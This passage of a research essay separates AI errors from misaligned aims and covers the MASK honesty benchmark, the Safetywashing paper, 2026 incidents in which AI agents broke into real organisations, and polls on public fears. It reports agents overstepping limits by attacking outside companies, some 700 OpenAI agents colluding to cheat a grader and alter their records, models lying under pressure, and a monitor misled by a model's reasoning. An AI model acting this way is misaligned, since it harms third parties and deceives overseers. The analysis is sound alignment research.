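Ren and colleagues then compared 27 models by the amount of computing used to train them. Models trained with more computing tended to be more accurate but less honest. The rank correlation with computing was 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty, where 100% means that two measures put the models in exactly the same order and −100% means that the orders are reversed.

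Part of the second result, the link between size and lying, arises because a model without a belief cannot lie. The smallest Llama model, with one billion parameters, lied in only 13.1% of cases, but it was openly honest in only 13.9%. In the remaining 73%, it evaded the question or had no consistent belief. When the researchers removed the cases without a belief, the link became weaker. They also gave models the same pressure prompt ten times and counted a lie if a model lied even once. On that stricter measure, again without the cases that lacked a belief, the link disappeared. The claim that larger models were not more honest is therefore better supported than the claim that they were less honest.

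Asking ten times also shows that a single attempt can easily miss a lie. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases when asked once, but in 42.1% of cases it lied at least once in ten attempts. It must often have lied on some attempts and not on others. Hägele and colleagues' method would count much of that inconsistency as variance, and so as a sign of confusion, even though each lie contradicted something the model otherwise consistently held to be true.

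Two checks suggest that MASK usually measures what it is supposed to. When people labelled 150 examples, their labels agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, after it had left the role it was playing, whether its earlier statements were true. Its answers matched the benchmark's results in 83.6% of cases.

### What MASK cannot detect

MASK covers only outright false statements. A chatbot that kept quiet about a product's defect would pass, even if its silence misled the customer. The researchers also build the intent to deceive into the situation instead of testing whether the model has it. The model may only be playing along with the operator.

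Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty scores of two small Llama 2 models by 12.2% and 8.8%, which suggests that playing along explains some of the lies. But many lies remained. In another experiment, researchers asked models to choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report, and used the choices to estimate how much each model valued honesty. Models that appeared to value it more also lied less. This is some evidence of a lasting tendency, though a model's choices in a questionnaire may differ from what it would do in a real situation.

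The most serious difficulty is that the researchers learn what a model believes by asking it, so a model that hid the truth even from a neutral questioner would appear to hold a false belief. The table shows how both methods would classify a chatbot that dates the treaty of 1721 to 1719, depending on why it gives the wrong date.

| Why the chatbot answers 1719 | Result of asking many times | Result on MASK |
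|---|---|---|
| It learned the wrong year | All bias | Inaccurate but honest |
| It never learned the year and guesses evenly among several, including the right one | Half bias, half variance | No belief |
| It learned 1721 but gives 1719 whenever someone applies pressure | No error without pressure, all bias with it | Accurate but lying |
| It learned 1721 but gives 1719 to everyone | All bias | Inaccurate but honest |

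Neither method can distinguish a chatbot that learned the wrong year from one that conceals the right year from everyone. MASK's indirect questions make concealment harder because the chatbot would have to give consistent false answers, though a capable model might manage that. Researchers could try to bring out the hidden year by steering the model's activations, as Simhi and colleagues did, but even if that worked, they would still need to explain why the chatbot had answered 1719.

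Ren and colleagues also tried changing models' internal representations, but to make them more honest. This raised the scores of the two Llama 2 models by 6.6% and 13.1%. Other researchers have since used MASK to test similar methods, as in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025).

### Safety tests that measure ability

MASK grew out of a complaint about earlier tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the benchmarks that developers cite as evidence of safety measure anything apart from general ability. If they do not, a company can train a more capable model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety. The paper's title names this practice, which need not be deliberate.

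The researchers first gave each model a general ability score that combined its results on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used the single weighting of the tests that best captured the differences between models. For the 26 chat models, the score accounted for about 71% of the variation across the tests. The researchers then calculated this score's rank correlation with each safety benchmark, arranging every benchmark's scale so that a higher score meant a safer model.

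| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, for research on oversight | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
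| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing, have a correlation of 81.5%. By that standard, TruthfulQA was largely another test of ability. The larger InstructGPT models could therefore have made their gains on it without any change in their aims. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half the benchmarks they studied were closely tied to general ability.

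Other correlations were negative, with more capable models more likely to repeat the answer a user preferred. People who see every fault in a chatbot as a lack of ability would have expected the opposite. The researchers suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge tend to rise with ability, while scores on tests of how models tend to behave may not, but they warn against assuming this about any test without measuring it.

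The choice of formula can change what a test measures. A model that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time has no calibration error, and neither does one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. But the Brier score, a common measure of the quality of probability estimates, also depends on accuracy. For right-or-wrong predictions, it gives the first model 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and the second 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Lower is better, so the second model looks about five times worse at expressing uncertainty when it is only less accurate. Across the language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

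Ren and colleagues concluded from these correlations that many of the distinctions people make between alignment and capability are "distinctions without a difference", and they called alignment theory a counterproductive guide for research. But their evidence comes from benchmarks such as MT-Bench, which measure alignment only in the broad sense, so it does not show that alignment in the narrow sense is the same thing as capability. They also note that these benchmarks miss any dangerous exceptions that persist as models improve.

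A benchmark that correlates strongly with ability can still be useful, because users benefit when a model has fewer misconceptions, whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues argued that safety researchers should leave such problems to ordinary AI progress and work on those that will remain or get worse. They asked the makers of new safety benchmarks to report how closely scores follow ability and to design tests that separate the two. MASK does both to some extent, by scoring a model's beliefs separately from its statements and reporting how each score varies with computing power.

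Some researchers still use capability tests to study misalignment. Hägele and colleagues used GPQA to study how misalignment changes with intelligence, although *Safetywashing* had classified it as a capability test two years earlier. They examined the pattern of errors rather than the score, so they were not simply treating a capability score as a measure of alignment. But a model can easily make mistakes on a science exam, and it has little reason to answer wrongly on purpose.

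The correlations also depend on which models the researchers compare. *Safetywashing* covered models available in 2024, and training against flattery since then may have changed the result for sycophancy. More fundamentally, a correlation measures only differences between models, so it could not reveal a wrong aim that every model had learned to the same degree.

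## How the agent breaches of 2026 were explained

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into the computer systems of real organisations during security tests. The agents had written out their reasoning, in some cases over more than a thousand actions, so investigators had far more evidence than a single wrong answer in a chat would provide. Even so, people disagreed about whether the agents had made mistakes or had pursued something their operators did not want, and Anthropic changed its answer within about two months.

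### What Anthropic had told its models

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes incidents that happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which testers hide a piece of information on a machine and ask a model to break in and find it. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. The prompts also did not tell the models which systems they were allowed to attack. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model got into a real organisation's systems.

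Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models. It was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with almost the same name. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company's system was real, and in two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Recognising that the system was real never led it to stop, and it took data from the company's systems.

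Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early in the run, the model reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that the internet it had reached was simulated. It justified the attack partly by pointing to the systems' date of 2026, which it took as proof that they were staged. Bing's Sydney had made a similar mistake when it insisted that the year was 2022, though this only annoyed a user who wanted to see a film.

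The sixth run involved a newer research model that Anthropic used internally. When its target became unreachable, the model searched elsewhere, mistook the real systems it found for part of the exercise, and broke into a company's application. It stopped when it later concluded that the company was real.

In July, Anthropic judged these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) Anthropic argued that the models had done what the exercise asked while holding a false belief that was arguably reasonable given their prompt. It saw no model pursuing a goal of its own and was encouraged that the newest model had stopped. But it added that Mythos 5 had gone further than a model ideally should, whatever it believed.

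If the models did not know what they were doing, Shah and colleagues would classify the harm as a mistake, like the burnt-out transmission line in their example. Anthropic's main evidence that the models did not know was what they had written about their own situation.

### Correcting the models' beliefs

In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment and withdrew part of its earlier account. It had found a fourth incident, from January, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. It now called Claude's actions misaligned and identified two faults. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed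 based only on what Claude said it believed.

Some of the best evidence came from rerunning parts of the incidents. Researchers took the record of an incident up to a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen, and had the model continue from there many times. If a model attacks a company only because it wrongly thinks the company is fictional, correcting the error should stop the attack.

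Opus 4.7 had not made that error. When researchers paused the attack and asked whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time. But it also said 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. Adding evidence that the company was long established barely changed its behaviour, and it still interacted with the company's system in about two-thirds of reruns. That figure fell to 23% when the researchers added a notice on the system forbidding access, and most of the remaining interaction was reading. With a direct note from the operator, the figure fell to zero.

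The model's conduct therefore depended on a belief about permission that it had hardly examined. It raised the question of permission in only 1.5% of reruns, but when researchers asked who had granted permission, it conceded every time that its actions were not allowed.

The internal research model tried to find out whether the internet was real and got the answer wrong. Its written reasoning treated 31% of the evidence as pointing to the real internet, while a separate copy of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece, judged that 66% did. The belief affected what the model did. It stopped every time the researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, and it never stopped when they replaced the company's name with a fictional one.

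The reruns also weakened the encouraging part of the July account. When restarted from the point where it had originally backed off, the research model backed off again within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have continued indefinitely. When researchers asked whether it would continue if it knew the target was real, it answered no 225 times out of 300. In 210 of those cases it then continued anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing its plan.

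The test contributed to this behaviour by giving the model no way to quit. When the researchers gave the research model a command to quit a broken task without penalty, it used the command every time within four turns of losing its target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the January incident, had tried to quit after accidentally making its target unreachable, but the command did not work, and it tried seven more times. It also broke into a third party's system, apparently believing it was part of the exercise, and never questioned whether it had permission.

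### A belief that suited the task

Mythos 5 is the hardest case to classify. When signs of reality were added just before it committed to its plan, the rate at which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it continued to act outside its test environment in about 45% of reruns, with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and in 22% of those reruns it then looked for a simulated way to upload it.

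Anthropic also compared how the model read evidence during the incident with how separate copies read it afterwards. The copies, which saw each piece alone and without the preceding context, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. This comparison exaggerates the bias, because the missing context included the statement that there was no internet access. It was reasonable for the model to give that statement a lot of weight, and testers often build realistic details into their simulations.

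Even a strong assurance that a setting is simulated should give way to enough contrary evidence. Suppose the prompt justified 99% confidence in a simulation, and each independent clue was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulated one. After seven clues, the odds would be 128 to 99 in favour of the real internet. The model had far more than seven clues, yet its answers moved in the opposite direction. Shortly after it committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers to the researchers' questions that it might affect the real world. By the time it published the package, that figure was close to zero.

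The model's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time normally and 27% of the time when the researchers described the answer as private. When it admitted a small chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it switched 56% of the time to saying it was certain that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

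None of this shows that Mythos 5 was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. Tools for interpreting its internal activations showed signs of "this is real" at 19% of the points where its reasoning called the environment simulated, but those tools can invent content. People also talk themselves into convenient beliefs, and we don't usually call that lying. But a model that tends to believe whatever lets it finish a task can cause the same damage as one that knows the truth and ignores it.

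Such a belief can also mislead the people and systems watching the model. When Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic's staff had trusted the same kind of statement in July.

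### What OpenAI's agents knew

OpenAI's agents were less confused about where they were. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI. The agents were working on ExploitGym, the test of whether agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Under their instructions, they could use only one specified flaw in each program and would fail if they used any other approach. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be attacked in that way, which means many agents had impossible tasks.

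OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The investigators found agents writing that the attack was outside their task, and none that had concluded it was an intended part. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task and gave its reasons for going ahead: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

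A few agents held back. One decided that the attack was malicious and took no part. Another asked the group's permission to email a researcher for access to private data, but dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would manipulate a real person. So agents could recognise an ethical limit and sometimes respected one, but the group still went on breaking into a company. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some saw no way to do it, and others thought it was not their task.

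The agents mainly wanted to cheat on the test. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in how the scoring worked, and for about 60 this was the main motive. Within hours of starting to communicate, agents had worked out how to produce the secret answer to any task without solving it. But they expected a grader to read their records and reject an answer obtained the wrong way, so they hoped to find information at Hugging Face that would help them fool it.

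OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had and received full marks. A factual error therefore helped cause the attack on Hugging Face. Correcting it might have prevented the attack, but the agents would still have cheated. Correcting a belief can prevent a particular harm without changing the aim behind it, so if a model stops when it learns the truth in the reruns of Anthropic's incidents, that doesn't establish that its aims are good.

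The agents' exact goal is less clear. Seeking a high score explains most of what they did, but some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, and they may have taken other agents' messages as instructions. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, because its agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question.

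The inquiry had other limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators wrote that they had disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They could not question the internal research model that made up about 95% of the attackers. The remaining 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators had to rely on the same model to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. Their estimates of how many agents held each view are therefore rough, but the quotations in which agents call the attack out of bounds are direct evidence.

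### Which runs were mistakes

The table sorts the agents by what they appeared to believe and what, if anything, changed their behaviour.

| Agent | Apparent belief | What changed its behaviour | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | The systems belonged to the exercise | Unknown: Anthropic has not run these tests | Mainly a mistake, but a careless one |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real and probably taking part | Learning that it had no permission | A reckless assumption about permission |
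| Anthropic's research model | The internet was a copy | Accepting that the target was real | A mistaken belief that suited the task |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated, with signs of doubt | A flat statement that the target was real | A mistaken belief that suited the task and did little to guide its conduct |
| OpenAI's agents | Hugging Face was real and out of bounds | Ethical doubts, but rarely | A knowing breach of the rules |

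No run is purely an honest mistake. The run by the early Opus 4.6 comes closest, because the model tried to stop and did not invent a theory to explain away the evidence. But it read one person's private information without checking whether it was allowed to.

The OpenAI case is the clearest example of a wrong aim. Großmann's rule is that people should judge a system against targets fixed beforehand. The agents failed by that rule, because OpenAI had written down which flaw they could use and they knew it. Anthropic's prompts did not limit where the models could look, so Opus 4.7 broke the rules only if an unstated limit counts, though a human tester would probably have understood that a stranger's company was off limits. Christiano's well-meaning assistant might also misjudge what an employer would want, but an assistant who suspects the employer would object and avoids asking is no longer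 simply trying to do what the employer wants.

The two incidents also differ in scale and in how much the agents tried to deceive. Anthropic found that each of its runs involved a single model that worked on its assigned exercise and did not try to hide what it had done. OpenAI's agents worked together for days, and at least 20% of those METR studied showed interest in altering their own records. The purpose was to fool the automated grader, and the agents rarely wrote about hiding anything from people.

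### Whether good behaviour in chat carried over

Anthropic had given its models their usual safety training, and GPT-5.6 Sol was a model the public could use. The companies had switched off only the filters that block requests for cyberattacks. The incidents therefore show that a model can give considerate answers to millions of users and still attack an outside company after hours of failing at a task. They are direct evidence against the assumption that behaviour people approve of in conversation carries over to conditions unlike those of training.

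The conditions were very unusual, however, because the testers had instructed the models to attack something. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It simulated the incidents to find out how general the problem was. In an exercise with no solution inside the permitted area, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

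These percentages are hard to interpret. The AI that ran the simulations was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. In every harmful run, the model had also expressed a correct belief that something about the situation was fake, so those runs do not show that it was willing to cause real harm. Anthropic worries that a model may reach the same conclusion when it is wrong, as Mythos 5 did in the real incident.

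The recklessness also appeared outside hacking exercises, in simulations of ordinary software and data work where a model could finish its task only by testing or breaking the boundary of its environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its models on this test, but its own chart puts Claude Sonnet 4.6 higher, at 70%.

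Anthropic searched its training records and found no single cause. Between 1.7% and 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes, depending on the stage of training, contained mild forms of biased reasoning, most often an argument that the tests would not check for a broken rule. The rate did not rise as training went on, which suggests that training did not directly reward this reasoning. But when Anthropic tested eight production models in a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, none joined the attack, while a version deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. This supports the idea that learning to exploit flawed tasks in training can lead to worse behaviour elsewhere.

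Garriga-Alonso had argued that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure. The improvement in the newer models fits that view and counts against any simple claim that wrong aims get worse as models become more capable. But developers can learn only from failures they notice. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic looked for its own incidents only after OpenAI disclosed one, and it found the January incident in August. Its pre-release audits, the kind Leike used to measure progress, had not revealed misalignment this severe, so anyone who relied on such audits to call alignment solved would have been wrong about Mythos 5.

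### The word "rogue"

"Rogue" suggests a system that has thrown off human control to pursue its own ends, and journalists applied it to very different events. Fortune (2026) wrote of OpenAI's "rogue models". According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization*, OpenAI said two of its agents "went rogue". METR later counted about 700 attackers running on two models. The word partly fits them, because they knowingly ignored their instructions and organised themselves without permission. But they were mostly trying to pass a test that OpenAI had given them.

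The word "rogue" fits Anthropic's fourth incident much less well. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* used it in the headline for the early Opus 4.6, which had tried eight times to give up. Reports also differed over whether Claude had escaped from anything. Another Fortune (2026) article said the models broke out of a supposedly isolated environment. Anthropic had written that the models used a path left open by mistake and did not deliberately try to escape. A reader of the Fortune account would think the models had forced their way out, when the builders had left the path open and told the models it was closed.

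Milder wording can mislead as well. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* opened by describing models that gained unauthorised access to the open internet, but it was more serious that they then got into other people's systems.

Willison (2026), the programmer who had written about Sydney, put it differently on his blog: "OpenAI accidentally exploited Hugging Face". "Accidentally" is a fair description of what the company did, because nobody at OpenAI had planned the attack, but it would be false of the agents, which attacked on purpose. People who call the event an accident may therefore agree on every fact with people who call it deliberate, if the first group is describing the company and the second the agents.

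There is good reason to name the company when explaining an attack, because people who hear only that an AI went rogue may not learn about the decisions that made the attack possible. METR reports that OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI paused some tests, fixed the weakness that agents had used to gain control of an internal system, and approved a restart on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the new runs. Anthropic had failed to check that its test machines were offline, and believes that none of its incidents would have happened if they had been.

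But the models' behaviour was a fault in its own right, separate from the companies' failures. An isolated machine would have kept Mythos 5 away from real victims without making it more careful. Anthropic's July account had contrasted operational failure with alignment failure, as if evidence for one counted against the other. By September, the company was treating secure machines and well-behaved models as separate layers of protection, both of which had failed.

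Readers also disagreed on how much the incidents reveal about the future. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised clients that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern", but that the risk was no longer hypothetical. One of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one people would get.

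The investigator's warning makes a persuasive case that agents can understand that an action is forbidden and still carry it out together, which chatbot mistakes could never establish. It does not settle how far the agents would go. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations to ask whether the agents would have done something even more severe in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR spent six days at OpenAI and covered neither question. Anthropic has agreed to give METR at least eight weeks to investigate the company's own four incidents.

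## What is known about the effect on opinion and policy

Calling an AI system "rogue" or a false answer a "lie" may change what readers fear, but researchers have rarely measured these effects. Surveys give a fair idea of what worries people about AI, but much less evidence on whether people confuse errors with wrong aims. There is even less evidence about governments.

### "Hallucinating", "lying" and "bullshitting"

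Around 2000, computer vision researchers used "hallucination", without meaning it as a criticism, for a program that sharpened a blurry image by inventing plausible pixels. Later researchers applied the word to errors, but did not agree on which ones. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched 14 databases and found 333 papers that defined the word for language models. Even within machine translation, some papers defined a hallucination as fluent but irrelevant text and others as fluent but inadequate text. Some medical researchers object to the word altogether because it associates a software fault with schizophrenia.

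Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting* (2023) was an early call for a blunter term than "hallucinating". Hicks, Humphries and Slater made the fullest case for it in an academic paper and then in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a liar wants to hide the truth while a bullshitter doesn't care what it is. When Macbeth hallucinates a dagger, the eyesight that normally tells him about the world has gone wrong. They argue that nothing comparable has gone wrong when ChatGPT invents a court case, because it was only ever producing text that sounds human, and that "it's bullshitting even when it says true things".

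Hicks, Humphries and Slater think a misleading word such as "hallucination" gives people a false idea of how the technology works, encourages them to see a mind in it, and may shift blame from the people who build and use it. In a passage from their academic paper quoted by Nordot, they add that talk of hallucination feeds hype about what chatbots can do and could cause needless alarm.

Each of these words also implies a cause. "Hallucinating" implies that the chatbot was trying to report the facts and made a mistake. "Lying" implies that it had the facts and set out to mislead, which would usually be a wrong aim. "Bullshitting" implies that it was aiming at something other than truth, much as Yudkowsky and Soares describe a model that tries to sound like a confident lawyer. A reader who accepts "lying" or "bullshitting" may therefore accept, without evidence, the bridging premise that errors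 come from wrong aims.

"Bullshit" does not fit every error either. Simhi and colleagues found models answering wrongly despite having the relevant knowledge, and Ren and colleagues found models contradicting their own beliefs. Some false answers are therefore more than plausible text, although Hicks, Humphries and Slater see little reason to think that a chatbot's outputs are connected to any internal representation.

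Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all the mental metaphors. A metaphor explains something unfamiliar by comparing it to something familiar. They say this can fail because the two things are too different, because nobody can tell which of their parts correspond, or because the supposedly familiar thing is itself unclear.

Some critics argue that "hallucination" is the wrong word for chatbot errors, for three reasons. A hallucination is a conscious experience, and there is no evidence that chatbots have any. It happens during perception, whereas producing text is a kind of action. And researchers disagree about what human hallucinations are. The critics also object to "confabulation", which means filling a gap in memory with an invented story, because a chatbot has no personal past to misremember.

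Pantsar and Fabry also object to the word "bullshit". Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish hard bullshit, which a speaker produces in order to mislead people about his agenda, from soft bullshit, which involves no such intention. They are confident only that ChatGPT produces the soft kind. Pantsar and Fabry reply that even soft bullshit requires an agenda, and that a chatbot has none. Against the claim of hard bullshit, they argue that describing a chatbot as if it had intentions may be useful but does not give it any. They prefer to call a wrong answer "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" or "wrong".

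These plain words have the advantage of leaving the cause open until somebody has investigated it. They cannot replace the other vocabulary, because developers still need words for the causes once they have found them. A chatbot can have a wrong aim even if Pantsar and Fabry are right that it has no agenda in the human sense.

The word "misalignment" can also make a harm sound milder than it is. *Views on AI aren't binary* suggests, for example, that it is a euphemism to call a biased automated decision a mere misalignment when it affects someone's job prospects or criminal record.

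*Is ChatGPT lying to you?*, a TechRadar column, tries to correct one confusion but creates another. In it, the AI ethicist James Wilson says that chatbots do not lie and that their false answers are design flaws. The column then treats "scheming", in which a model pretends to follow the rules while secretly pursuing another goal, as a further symptom of the systems companies have built. Wilson blames the companies for not labelling their training text as fact or fiction. But Kalai and colleagues showed that pretraining would produce false statements even if the text contained no errors, so labelling could not eliminate them. Companies are responsible for both false answers and scheming, but the two may have different causes and remedies.

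All these writers predict that words affect beliefs, but they argue from philosophy and examples rather than from experiments on readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, suggests that describing AI in human terms may make speculative AI minds vivid to people. It adds that researchers have yet to establish how much the language itself contributes to public fears.

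### How the news sorts errors and loss of control

Studies of news coverage could show whether journalists confuse factual errors with misalignment, but much depends on how the researchers sort the articles. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to summarise the harms in each article and sort those harms into seven categories from an MIT repository that combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risk.

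One of the seven categories, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", covers both AI that is too weak for its job and AI with abilities that could cause mass harm. About 20% of the American articles fell into it, but that figure doesn't separate articles about malfunctions from articles about extinction. Hallucinations mostly belong to another category, misinformation, which also includes AI-generated falsehoods that mislead voters. An official who tracked AI risks with these seven categories would therefore lose the distinction between mistakes and wrong aims.

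The examples that Allaham and colleagues quote from this category suggest a political divide. Left-leaning American outlets wrote about weak systems, such as a ChatGPT with crude guardrails that users could easily break. Right-leaning outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind or escaping human control. If this pattern is general, two readers could agree that AI is unsafe but have different dangers in mind. However, the researchers did not count how often the pattern occurred, and only about 460 of their articles came from outlets rated as right-wing.

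*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) used finer categories. Two of its authors labelled 1,060 harms reported in the news and put 38 under existential risks, 20 under performance risks, 54 under information risks and 140 under economic risks. Existential risks thus made up less than 4% of the sample. The results show that researchers can code errors and catastrophe separately, but not whether journalists used one as evidence for the other, because the study counted subjects rather than arguments. If a journalist reported a chatbot's invented citation and concluded that AI was slipping out of control, the story would add one to each of two totals.

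### What people tell pollsters

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, conducted in June 2025. In the survey, 57% rated the risks of AI to society as high or very high. Asked to give the main reason in their own words, 27% of this group said that AI would erode human skills and relationships, which was the most common answer. Another 18% mentioned its effect on accurate information, and 17% mentioned people's ability to control it. These last two groups each make up about 10% of all adults surveyed.

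Pew's categories of worry about accurate information and about control cover more than a chatbot that invents a date or an AI that pursues a goal of its own. The report illustrates the first worry with a man who feared that AI could create misinformation much faster than people can, and the second with a man who expected society to regulate AI too slowly. Some respondents may have had chatbot errors or AIs with their own goals in mind, but the percentages do not show how many. Similar percentages for the two categories therefore do not establish that people fear errors and loss of control about equally, or that they keep them apart.

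In the same survey, Pew found that 61% of adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. A person might say this because a phone company has replaced its staff with a chatbot. The figure doesn't show that most Americans fear losing control of AI, because the survey question used "control" in a different sense.

Civiqs polled more than 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025 for *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) and found that two-thirds did not trust AI to be safe. The main reasons they gave in their own words were that AI produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can misuse it, and that there is too little control and regulation. Respondents who cited inaccuracy used "safe" roughly as supporters of the broad sense use "aligned", so that a wrong answer counts against it. This usage is consistent as long as they do not infer from the errors that the AI has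 a wrong aim.

Later polls confirm that many people doubt what AI tells them. In Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026), a May survey of 1,519 people, 86% were at least somewhat concerned about misinformation in AI output, 82% about job losses and 81% about bias. In a Quinnipiac University (2026) poll released in March, 80% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned about AI in general. Only 21% trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, although 51% used AI for research.

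The two figures in Quinnipiac's poll do not establish that people worry about AI because it gets things wrong. Someone might distrust a chatbot's answers but worry chiefly about losing a job. Even a survey that asked the same people about inaccurate answers and loss of control would face a similar difficulty, because an anxious person may rate every danger on the list highly.

Pew's results also give little support to the idea that chatbot mistakes have convinced the public that AI is weak. When Pew asked adults about what they had heard, 36% thought people had made AI out to be a smaller deal than it really is, and 21% thought people had made it out to be a bigger deal. The question does not mention catastrophe, so it measures only how important people think AI is in general.

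Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports on a July 2026 online survey that asked 5,154 adults to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48%. People who used AI every day averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics of how it works. Many people could well confuse an AI's errors with wrong aims when they know so little about the technology, but the low scores do not show that they do.

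### Whether one fear crowds out another

The best experiments in this area address a related question, whether stories about human extinction distract people from the harm that AI does now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run between February and June 2024. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

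Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the headlines consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real ones in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each, how likely each was within ten years, and how great its impact would be.

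Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. The closest result to a distraction effect came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This effect disappeared in the larger third experiment, where the estimate was slightly positive.

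Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of the effects were real, about three or four of 69 tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so they adjusted their results for the number of tests. After this adjustment, the drop in the second experiment just missed the threshold (*p* = 0.051).

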